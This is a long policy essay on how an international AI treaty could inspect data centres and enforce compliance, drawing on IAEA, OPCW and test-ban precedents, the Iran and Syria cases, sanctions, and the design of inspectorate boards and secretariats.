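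It is therefore hard to get an inspection started, though once one is under way it is also fairly hard to stop. An inspection can last 60 days, or 130 with an extension. Extending it requires 26 votes, as does any drilling. If the Council finds a request abusive, it can make the requester pay for the preparations and suspend its right to request more inspections.

Nobody has been able to use this procedure because the treaty is not in force. Several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. The staff have only practised the procedure, including in a large exercise in Jordan in 2014.

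| | IAEA special inspection | Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Test ban on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Secretariat | Any member | Any member |
| Vote | Majority of those voting, to insist | 31 of 41, to stop it | 30 of 51, to start it |
| If the board does nothing | The state can refuse | It goes ahead | It does not happen |
| Time limit | None for access | Access within 108 hours of arrival | Arrival within six days of the request |
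| Record | Two attempts by 2010, one refused | None known | Treaty not in force |

Suppose an AI body had a council of 41 states, of which 20 supported an inspection, 10 opposed it and 11 abstained. Under the chemical weapons rule, the inspection would go ahead, because blocking it would take 31 votes. Under the test ban rule, scaled to 41 seats, it would need 25 votes in favour and would fail. Under the IAEA rule, the council would call on the state to grant access, by 20 votes to 10, but the state could still refuse.

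Abstentions would be common in an AI body, because many members would depend on the United States or China for chips and models. Requiring yes votes to start an inspection would therefore protect those two countries most. Small states might be just as reluctant to accuse them, which is an argument for letting the secretariat start inspections too. The Additional Protocol is the most useful precedent, because states have widely accepted it and inspectors regularly use it.

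### Seven inspections or three

States can also avoid a vote by agreeing on a yearly quota of inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to do this in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the suspect sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, as another article in War on the Rocks recounts.

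Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the result of a seismologist's calculation. The United States had asked for 20 inspections in 1960, and the change since then came partly from better instruments and partly from bargaining. President Kennedy needed the Senate to approve any treaty, while Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy.

A hypothetical example shows how much the difference between seven and three inspections mattered. Suppose there are 70 doubtful tremors in a year and inspectors pick at random. If one is a secret test, seven inspections have a 10% chance of catching it and three have a 4% chance. If ten are secret tests, the chance of catching at least one is 68% with seven inspections and 37% with three. Real inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors and do better. Seven inspections are clearly better against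 a series of tests, but a government can't determine by calculation alone whether a 68% chance is enough.

The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty that the two countries signed that summer left out underground tests, the only kind for which they needed such inspections. They later agreed on quotas in New START, signed in 2010, which allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year each, with no vote by anyone else. A similar quota might suit Washington and Beijing better than having a council of other states vote on inspections, but they would first have to decide how much unexplained computing each could tolerate.

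### What an inspector could check at a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks. They have to confirm that declared computing was what the developer claims, and that nobody did undeclared computing in a known or hidden data centre.

The simplest check is to count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes confidential inventories of each site's hardware, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that plants give the IAEA. The paper rates this as hardly feasible for now, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists.

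Power meters show roughly how heavily the chips have been used. The cluster of 50,000 H100s in the earlier example draws about 70 megawatts during training. If it drew that much for ten weeks and the declared jobs account for only seven of them, the operator has to explain up to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But jobs differ in how efficiently they use chips, and Baker and colleagues list modelling this as an open problem.

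Usage logs record which customer ran what, on how many chips and for how long. An operator can alter an ordinary log, so inspectors would want a cryptographic record. The chip, or a device attached to it, computes and signs a short digital fingerprint of the code and the model. If anyone changes the files later, they will no longer match the fingerprint.

To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat small parts of it. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and hands over the fingerprints. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, rerun them on a computer both sides trust, and see whether they arrive at the next saved copy. If the developer has faked a share f of the intervals and inspectors rerun n of them, then

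chance of catching at least one fake ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of a training run's intervals are faked, rerunning 60 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. For a run with 10,000 intervals, that repeats only 0.6% of the work, which about 300 H100s could do in ten weeks. The check is difficult because chips do not always produce identical results, and a developer might design code or data to fool it. Even a perfect check would not reveal a second, undeclared run.

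In July 2025, Baker and colleagues considered only a few methods close to ready. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, but they depend on how many insiders know the truth and how loyal they are. Some chips already have security features that could help, but versions able to withstand a determined state still needed research, as did taps on the cables between chips and tamper-proof cases for servers. Later work has not removed these obstacles. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, favours having chips certify their own use under an IAEA-like body, but counts older chips already in service as a problem.

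In 2026, an inspectorate could count chips, read power meters and interview staff, but it could not yet prove what a chip had computed without the owner's cooperation. It would also need help to find hidden sites. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, about half as many as would have to be in one place for satellites to detect them reliably.

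The timing of the chemical weapons procedure would also have to change. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, and an operator with a fast connection could copy it to another site in under half an hour. The host would have 108 hours before it had to admit inspectors, and the exit monitoring covers vehicles but not network cables. A surprise visit to a data centre would therefore be of limited use unless the chips had been producing tamper-evident records long before anyone became suspicious.

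### Warrants and refusals

National law can weaken even a strong treaty right to inspect. In the United States, an owner can refuse to admit a challenge inspection team, and the government then needs a criminal warrant, according to the Department of Commerce's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* (2023). A judge must find probable cause to issue one, and an unexplained gap in a power record might not be enough. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to take account of its constitutional limits on searches.

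Congress went further in the 1998 implementing law, which allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The president could therefore stop an inspection alone, although the treaty requires 31 states to agree before one is stopped. If Congress added the same clause to an AI law, the president could put most of the world's frontier compute out of inspectors' reach.

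Data centre operators usually promise their customers confidentiality, so a national law would have to override those contracts to allow inspections. It would also have to protect employees who report violations, which is hardest when the government itself has ordered that the violations be concealed.

### Secrets

A government with no violation to hide might still refuse an inspection because it could expose military and commercial secrets. An article in War on the Rocks considers a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs to each other. To check a declaration, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From this, they could work out how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve its military. Companies would worry that an inspection could reveal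 their training methods or let someone steal a copy of the model.

The IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate have ways to protect secrets, but only some would work for AI. A state can reject individual IAEA inspectors and can ask them to read sensitive design documents on its own premises. An AI body could copy both rules. In a chemical weapons inspection, the host can cover or log off its computers, because inspectors can wipe a surface for traces without looking at a screen. The same rule would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection, because the evidence is in the computers.

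Supporters of technical verification reply that inspectors do not need to see the secrets. With confidential computing, some chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read, and sign a statement of which program ran. The two governments could agree on a program that reads the logs and reports only whether any run exceeded the threshold. Baker and colleagues add that devices outside the chip could do similar work, and both sides could examine these devices before anyone installed them.

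This would greatly reduce what inspectors learn, but even dull data can reveal a lot in combination. The War on the Rocks article warns that a series of compliance reports, set beside satellite images, hiring and power use, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Analysts with better AI could also learn more from stored reports later. A yes or no sent once a quarter would reveal much less than weekly totals, but would also give inspectors less warning and fewer clues.

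The other weakness is that both sides have to trust the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could steal the keys that confidential computing systems use to sign their statements. A state that owns the building has plenty of time to try this. China would also have to trust that American-designed chips contain no backdoors, and the United States would have to trust the same of Chinese chips. Confidential computing therefore works well for limiting what honest parties reveal to each other, but inspectors can't yet rely on it to catch a government that is determined to cheat.

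## What happens after a breach

When inspectors find a breach, or a government refuses to let them look, somebody has to decide whether the state has broken its agreement and, if so, make it comply. Under the IAEA's system, the agency's staff report the facts, its Board of Governors decides whether they amount to "non-compliance", and the UN Security Council decides on serious penalties.

### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

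In Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the founders wrote most of this procedure as a series of duties, using the word "shall". Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, shows that officials and governments have much more discretion in practice. A suspected state can delay or block the process at every stage:

1. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General. The safeguards department first decides which violations deserve a special report. A state can slow it down by withholding records or answering questions a few at a time.
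2. The Director General passes the report to the Board. In 2003 the agency's lawyers advised Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, that he could choose whether and when to do this, and whether to use the word "non-compliance". Governments therefore have a reason to lobby him.
3. The Board decides by a majority of those voting whether non-compliance has occurred. Members have never agreed on a definition, and safeguards agreements oblige them to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure them. A state can promise to cooperate shortly before a meeting, or persuade friendly members to vote no.
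4. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Statute contains no deadline, so the Board can make a finding and postpone the report.
5. The Security Council can impose sanctions if nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) casts a veto.

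The IAEA's own penalties are weak. It can cut off assistance, and its General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. Neither penalty would do much harm to a government that has decided to build a bomb.

Findlay counts eight cases since 1991 that led to special reports. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counts six cases of non-compliance, probably because it leaves out South Korea and Egypt, where the Board made no formal finding. South Korean scientists had secretly produced small amounts of bomb material, but the Board accepted their government's assurance that it had not known about the work. The Board reported Romania and Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council took no action.

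In 2009 an international commission complained that political worries had delayed the finding against Iran by nearly three years. It wanted the IAEA to confine itself to technical judgements. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, defends the Board in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. He puts the delay at less than two years and argues that it gave diplomacy a chance. He adds that ElBaradei opposed a finding in 2005, so he probably would not have made one if the decision had been his. This suggests that independent officials are not always stricter than governments.

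### Iran from 2002 to 2026

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building secret nuclear plants. ElBaradei reported "breaches" in November 2003, but the Board made no finding of non-compliance because Iran had just promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend uranium enrichment. That agreement broke down in 2005, and the Board voted that September to find Iran non-compliant. China and Russia abstained, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005).

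| Date | Board decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Referral to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | New finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demand for full cooperation | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Further finding of non-compliance | 21 | 3 | 10 |
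| 9 September 2026 | Second referral | 23 | 3 | 8 |

After the 2006 referral, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, and in December it imposed sanctions. It tightened them several times up to 2010, with Russia and China voting in favour. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its programme, and the Council suspended the sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

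The June 2025 finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant, UN News (2025) reported. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. On 2 July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. In September Iran agreed on a way to resume inspections, but it cancelled that agreement after the November resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

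A second war began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's June resolution (2026) recorded that the agency could draw no conclusion about material Iran had previously declared. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, 15 months after the finding. The referral imposed no new sanctions, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Russia and China had voted against it, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) said the Council was unlikely to act. When the Council met on 27 October, the agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, again asked Iran for access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic.

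In mid-November Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the past quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran argues that the bombing made safe access impossible, while the Western governments reply that no technical obstacle remains. Before the strikes Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. Inspectors do not know where this stockpile is, and the agency says it cannot rule out that someone has diverted it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

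The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal tried to get around the veto with a procedure called "snapback". If a party to the deal complained, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto the continued suspension, but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

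Russia and China reject snapback as legally invalid and have hindered enforcement. In April 2026 they rejected eight candidates for the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions, and on 17 September they vetoed renewing its mandate. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the Council's committee on Iran has no chair and cannot work. Snapback therefore restored the sanctions in law without securing the cooperation needed to enforce them.

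The Board made referrals under the same article of the Statute in 2006 and 2026, but only the first led to sanctions, mainly because Russia and China had changed their position. Independent findings still had some value, since governments know how much uranium is missing only because inspectors had measured it. But the findings could not get inspectors back in, and Iran twice responded to a resolution by cooperating less.

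Force was the other alternative to the Council. Israel had prepared its attack long before the June 2025 vote, so the finding did not cause it, but the agency lost much of its access as a result of the attack. Governments with no faith in peaceful enforcement might use an AI inspectorate's report to choose targets for sabotage.

### Syria's lost vote

The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, found a way to name offenders despite a Russian veto. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW team to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several, including a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that autumn.

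OPCW members moved the work to their own organisation, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify attackers. Its investigators reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks with sarin or chlorine in March 2017. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and fix the problems in its declaration, but Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights to vote and to sit on the Council, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions.

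Russia opposed all of this but could not stop it, so majority voting can protect a finding from a powerful ally of the accused. But the vote came four years after the attacks, and the penalty was mild. Syria began to cooperate properly only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Losing membership rights would be a harsher penalty in an organisation that gave its members something valuable, such as access to markets or chips.

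### Losing access to markets and chips

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, build their proposal around that kind of access. Under what they call jurisdictional certification, an international organisation would certify countries after checking that their governments enforce minimum safety standards on the AI companies in their territory. Members would refuse to import goods from an uncertified country if AI was part of the product or its supply chain, and would stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to it. Each member would write these rules into its own law, so the Security Council would have no role.

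In civil aviation, the United States already restricts airlines whose home authorities don't supervise them according to international standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses those authorities, and in May 2021 it downgraded Mexico after finding that its authority fell short. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and Delta had to stop selling seats on Aeroméxico flights under its own flight numbers. US airlines could still expand in Mexico. Mexico changed its aviation law, and the FAA restored the rating in September 2023.

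The FAA did not need an international vote, and Mexico's airlines had a strong reason to press their government for reform even if they had broken no rules. An AI certificate would put the same pressure on a careless regulator. But it would also penalize careful developers for their government's failures, and 28 months is a long time for them to wait for a correction.

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose enforcing AI safety standards through market access. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would admit only AI that had passed agreed pre-release safety tests and an independent audit. They could also share laboratories and incident reports, and agree on common limits before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. Together these economies produce about as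 much as the United States, so few AI companies could ignore them all.

A small precedent suggests that excluding a company from a market can work quickly. In March 2023, 11 days after a leak from ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, added privacy notices and an age check, and returned within a month. But those changes were minor, and a company would be less willing to abandon a frontier model to stay in one market. It could leave the market and keep training. The governments threatening to exclude a product might also depend on it in their own hospitals, banks and armed forces.

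Cutting off chips works more slowly but limits training itself. In 2020 the United States barred chipmakers anywhere that used American technology from supplying the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. Huawei's revenue fell by about 29% in 2021, though by 2023 it was selling a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. An embargo doesn't affect chips that a developer already owns, so a ten-week training run already under way could still finish. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months. If a country got no new chips while others kept up that pace, its best cluster would have about 40% of the performance of theirs after a year.

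### RAND's model of mutual restraint

These penalties deter a government only if it expects them to matter after it has cheated. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon (2026), tests this with a model of two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, neither state can directly observe whether the other is complying.

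In the first stage, each state chooses how much oversight to impose on its AI industry beyond what it wants for domestic reasons. That oversight could include registers of computing power, licences and audits of data centres. In the second stage, the states interact repeatedly until AGI arrives. In every period, each state complies, races openly or cheats in secret.

Sytsma and Moon find that a state which cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove that it is complying. A government that thinks its cheating could cause a catastrophe that would also harm its own people has some reason not to cheat. But only the risk of detection can deter a government that would cheat to reach AGI first, and that risk deters less as AGI approaches because the other side has less time left to punish cheating.

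A simplified calculation, which is not RAND's own, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose AGI arrives in any given month with probability h, and the rival detects a secret run with probability p. Punishment then costs the cheat b in every later month until AGI arrives. The expected number of those months is (1 − h) ÷ h, so the threat deters cheating if the gain g is small enough:

g ≤ p × b × (1 − h) ÷ h

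Better inspection technology cannot fully make up for delay, because the threat deters less as the monthly chance of AGI rises. With a 50% chance of detection, the threat deters cheating for any gain up to 24.5 times b if the monthly chance of AGI is 2%, but only up to 2 times b if it is 20%. At 20%, even perfect detection would raise the limit only to 4 times b, which is less than the 4.9 times b achieved at 2% by inspectors who catch one cheat in ten.

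RAND recommends agreeing early on rewards or penalties that would apply after AGI arrives, depending on how each state behaved before. For example, one state could promise the other a share of the benefits if it complied. A government that won the race by cheating would probably not honour such a promise. RAND also suggests helping a rival build its oversight, since the more reluctant side limits how much restraint is feasible.

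The result depends on AGI being a finish line, after which ordinary punishment no longer works. If AI keeps improving and the leader never gets out of reach, there will always be time to retaliate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, is bleaker. In its opening model, the United States and China each choose once. Cooperation would bring them the most economic growth, but they end up sabotaging each other.

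### Acting before a training run ends

The example run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP takes about ten weeks, and few of the procedures described here have been that quick.

| Action | Counted from | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Italy orders OpenAI to stop processing data, 2023 | Data leak | 11 |
| Sea tribunal orders Ghana to release an Argentine navy ship, 2012 | Argentina's request | 31 |
| IAEA refers North Korea, 1993 | Its first formal signal to North Korea | 82 |
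| OPCW members suspend Syria's vote, 2021 | Investigators' first report | 378 |
| IAEA refers Iran, 2026 | Finding of June 2025 | 454 |
| Security Council sanctions Iran, 2006 | Finding of September 2005 | 455 |

An inspectorate would have fewer than 70 days, because a secret run starts before anyone notices it. If inspectors became suspicious after four weeks, they would have 42 days left. Even the North Korean referral, which was unusually fast, would have come too late.

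Italy's regulator and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea could act sooner because they issued temporary orders before settling the case. An AI treaty could let a panel of judges, or the body's chief, order a 30-day pause, which the governing board could vote to end. The developer would save a copy of the model and continue later if the suspicion proved wrong. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, leaving 50,000 H100s idle for 30 days would cost $72 million. A frontier developer could afford that, but it might worry more about losing a month to its competitors.

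A court can act fast enough to stop a training run, but only if the government that receives its temporary order is willing to obey. Ghana released the ship within days. In 2013 the same tribunal took 32 days to order Russia to free a Greenpeace ship and its crew in return for a bond. Russia refused to take part in the case and held the ship until the following summer.

### When the suspect has a veto

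The United States and China host most frontier training, and both can veto Security Council sanctions. The IAEA has little experience enforcing rules against states with a veto. The NPT allows only the five permanent members of the Council to have nuclear weapons, so they never had to accept comprehensive safeguards, and the IAEA's Board has never referred one of them for breaking such an agreement. An AI body would face this problem with its most important members from the beginning.

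The UN Charter offers little help in penalizing a breach. A state involved in a dispute must abstain when the Security Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it may vote on sanctions, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only recommend penalties. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and vetoed a Council resolution against itself, 141 states condemned the invasion in the Assembly. Western governments also imposed their own sanctions and froze about $300 billion of Russian reserves, but the war continued.

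A coalition would find it harder still to punish the United States over AI. The Netherlands could in theory withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, but ASML makes the light sources for them in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate immediately. Closing markets to American models would be more realistic if enough large economies joined and had other models to use. The United States has already used much of its leverage against China by restricting sales of its best chips. It could offer to relax those controls in return for compliance and restore them after a breach, but China would keep the chips already delivered.

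Each of the two countries could also threaten to end its own restraint if the other cheated, as in RAND's model. Neither would need anyone's permission. But carrying out the threat would restart the race that both had agreed to avoid, and the threat might not deter a government that expected AGI within months.

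## How member states control the board, the chief and the staff

Governments can weaken an inspectorate without vetoing anything, because they choose its chief, sit on its board and lend it experts. Political scientists usually study this with principal-agent theory, which they borrowed from economics. A principal gives a task to an agent who has more time or skill for it, but worries about how the agent will do it, as a homeowner worries that her builder may cut corners when she isn't watching. In an international organisation, the member states are the principals and the organisation is their agent. The states want its expertise and neutral reports, but fear that its staff will follow their own agenda.

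States have five main tools for preventing this, and the IAEA's members have most of them:

- **Appointment:** The Board of Governors appoints the Director General for four years, and the General Conference approves the choice.
- **Instruction:** The Statute places the Director General under the Board's control, but forbids the chief and the staff to take orders from any single government.
- **Reporting:** The Board meets several times a year and receives reports on what inspectors have found.
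- **Veto:** The agency cannot conclude a safeguards agreement or adopt a budget without the Board.
- **Dismissal:** The Statute does not mention removing a Director General, though the Board can refuse to reappoint one.

The theory fits international bodies imperfectly. *International Authority* (2017) points out that the principals, the member states, work inside the organisation and make many of the decisions themselves. A designer therefore has to decide how much power governments have over one another, as well as how much power the staff have over governments.

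### How researchers measure independence

Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson made an early attempt to measure independence in *The Independence of International Organizations* (2006). They noted that most arguments about what international organisations achieve assume some independence from states, but that nobody had measured it. They divided independence into autonomy (insulation from political influence), neutrality in disputes, and the powers members delegate. They turned these into coding rules, applied them to regional integration arrangements such as trade blocs, and tested explanations for why some are more independent than others.

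In *Measuring the Structural Autonomy of International Bureaucracies*, Bauer and Ege built a composite index of formal autonomy for secretariats only and applied it to 15 organisations. In later work they separated a secretariat's ability to form its own view from its ability to act on it. An AI inspectorate could easily have the first without the second, if its experts agreed that a training run was dangerous but had no right to publish their opinion.

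The largest project covers 76 organisations year by year from 1950. *International authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2023) extends it to 2019. According to *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (2017), researchers score 34 items from each organisation's written rules. The items cover who sits on each body and what that body may do in six areas: admitting members, suspending them, amending the founding treaty, setting the budget, dealing with unpaid dues and making policy.

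Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017), in *From Scoring to Aggregation*, combine the items into two scores between 0 and 1. Delegation measures how far bodies independent of governments set the agenda, take final decisions and settle disputes. Pooling measures how far states decide together without each having a veto. In its simplest form, the pooling score for one area is

pooling = weight × (proposal score + decision score) ÷ 2

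A rule that lets a single state act alone scores 0, consensus 0.33, a supermajority such as two thirds 0.66, and a simple majority 1. An automatic rule scores 0.5. The weight is 1 for a binding decision that needs no ratification, 0.75 if ratification by some members binds them all, and 0.25 if the decision is not binding or every member must ratify it.

The table applies these rules to the IAEA. The scores are approximate and are not the ones that Hooghe and colleagues assigned.

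| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Weight | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit a member | Board, by majority (1) | General Conference, by majority (1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Suspend a member | Board, by two thirds (0.66) | General Conference, by two thirds (0.66) | 1 | 0.66 |
| Amend the Statute | Any member (0) | General Conference, by two thirds (0.66) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Set the budget | Board, by two thirds (0.66) | General Conference, by two thirds (0.66) | 1 | 0.66 |
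| Penalise unpaid dues | Automatic (0.5) | Automatic (0.5) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Decide on safeguards | Any Board member (0) | Board, by majority (1) | 1 | 0.50 |

The average is about 0.6. Hooghe and colleagues found a mean of 0.35 in 2010 for the organisations they could follow since 1975. They name the IAEA among those that pool the most authority.

The IAEA scores much lower on delegation. Drafting the budget earns its secretariat some credit, but governments take the final decision in all six areas, as they do in nearly every organisation. In the dataset up to 2010, only two secretariats had ever taken final decisions of this kind: the authority that ran Europe's coal and steel community from 1952 to 1967, and the Commonwealth's secretariat, which has decided cases of unpaid dues since 2004.

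None of the six areas covers inspection, though. IAEA staff choose where to take samples, interpret the results and write the report, but the index is built on budgets and membership and doesn't count this work. The scores can therefore help someone designing an AI body compare voting rules, but judging whether inspectors can work freely requires other evidence.

Pooling and delegation are almost unrelated in the scores (a correlation of 0.14). For example, the International Maritime Organization's members decide by majority, but its staff of about 300 mostly provide secretarial support. The West African bloc ECOWAS has a powerful secretariat and court, but its governments can veto almost everything except peacekeeping.

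*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) compares 72 organisations and finds that those with more members tend to delegate more authority and also to pool more, meaning that states give up more of their vetoes. Organisations with a broader remit delegate more but pool less. The article's explanation is that vetoes become less workable as membership grows, while a broad remit affects more of each country's domestic politics, so governments want to keep their vetoes. If this is right, states would accept majority voting more readily in a body confined to the largest training runs than in one that regulated AI as a whole. The comparison covers a single year and cannot show that a narrow remit causes states to give up their vetoes.

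Founders should also settle the voting rules at the start. Hooghe and colleagues found that the organisations that pool the most authority usually set that level in their original design and have hardly changed it since.

### Seats and votes

Each year the IAEA's outgoing Board gives seats to the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, and to the most advanced state from any region that the ten leave out. In practice this fills 13 of the 35 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 Board members for two years, with a quota for each region. The leading nuclear states are therefore nearly permanent members, but each has one vote and no veto, so the Board could find Iran in breach over the objections of Russia and China.

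Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026 show how consensus lets a few states hold back a majority. Nearly 100 of the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons wanted a binding treaty soon, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and any one of them could block a proposal. Russia's procedural objections had already forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings that week. The states eventually agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding. Consensus did keep the military powers in the talks, and a treaty would be pointless without them. But an inspectorate that decided by consensus could not make a finding against a member that objected.

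Weighted voting is a third option. The International Monetary Fund bases votes mainly on the size of a country's economy. The United States has about 16.5% of them, and because the most important decisions need 85%, it can block those alone. If an AI body weighted votes by frontier compute, the United States, which has roughly 75%, could decide every majority vote alone. Weighting by the square root of each state's share would spread votes more evenly. Suppose China has 15% of the compute and ten other states have 1% each. The United States would get 38% of the votes, China 17% and the ten together 44%. If the ten voted as a bloc, any two of the three sides would have a majority. But if decisions needed two thirds, the United States could again block them alone.

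The IAEA's mix is probably the best model for an AI board, because it gives the leading states a reason to join without letting any one of them stop an investigation. The founders would have to decide what "most advanced" means. If they went by frontier compute, the United States and China would clearly qualify. Going by the chip supply chain would add the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it is not a UN member, and China would object to giving it a seat. A published measure, recalculated every few years, would make it harder for incumbents to keep a seat after falling behind.

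AI companies might also ask for seats. The International Labour Organization is a respectable precedent, as employers hold a quarter of the votes on its governing body and workers another quarter. But that organisation mainly negotiates labour standards, whereas an AI board would vote on findings about particular companies. Companies could advise on testing methods without a vote. A government should not vote on its own case either, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on challenge inspections.

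Reserved seats would leave some objections unanswered. A permanent seat for China, for example, would invite the same complaint about authoritarian influence that the United States made against the UN's scientific panel.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. In 2000 its members unanimously gave him a second term, to run until 2005. Early in 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and confrontational behaviour and asked him to resign. Bustani thought the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to his inspectors while Washington was building a case for war.

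He refused to go. In March the Executive Council voted on an American motion of no confidence, with 17 members in favour, 5 against and 18 abstaining. The motion failed because it needed two thirds of all 41 members. The United States, which paid about 22% of the budget, then called a special conference of all the member states, which removed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The conference also required two thirds, but counted only votes for and against, so the motion passed with 87%. It would have failed if abstentions had counted, because fewer than half of the states taking part voted for it.

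Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled the dismissal unlawful, reasoning that letting governments end a chief's term at will would expose international officials to political pressure. It awarded him his pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in damages. By then his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had been in office for a year.

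The tribunal compensated Bustani, but its ruling came too late to protect the office. An AI treaty could protect its chief better by listing the grounds for dismissal, having independent judges examine the charges before any vote, and requiring two thirds of all members to vote for removal. The OPCW had about 145 members in 2002, so under this rule the United States would have needed about 97 votes to remove Bustani, rather than the 48 it received.

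Governments can also wait until a chief's term ends and oppose reappointment. After Mohamed ElBaradei contradicted American claims about Iraq's nuclear programme, the United States opposed a third term for him at the IAEA in 2005. It found too little support, and the Board reappointed him. Other chiefs could be more vulnerable. Rafael Grossi won the post in 2019 with 24 of the Board's 35 votes, the minimum for the two-thirds majority he needed. With that threshold, 12 governments can block a chief's reappointment, so a chief who wants to stay has reason to keep them happy.

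A single long term removes this incentive. Judges on the European Court of Human Rights used to be able to stand for re-election. *Why States Create International Tribunals* (Helfer and Slaughter, 2005) describes a reform that gave them a single nine-year term instead, expressly to strengthen their independence. However, member states would be stuck with a poor chief for longer, so they would need a dismissal procedure that works.

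### How the UN chose its AI panel

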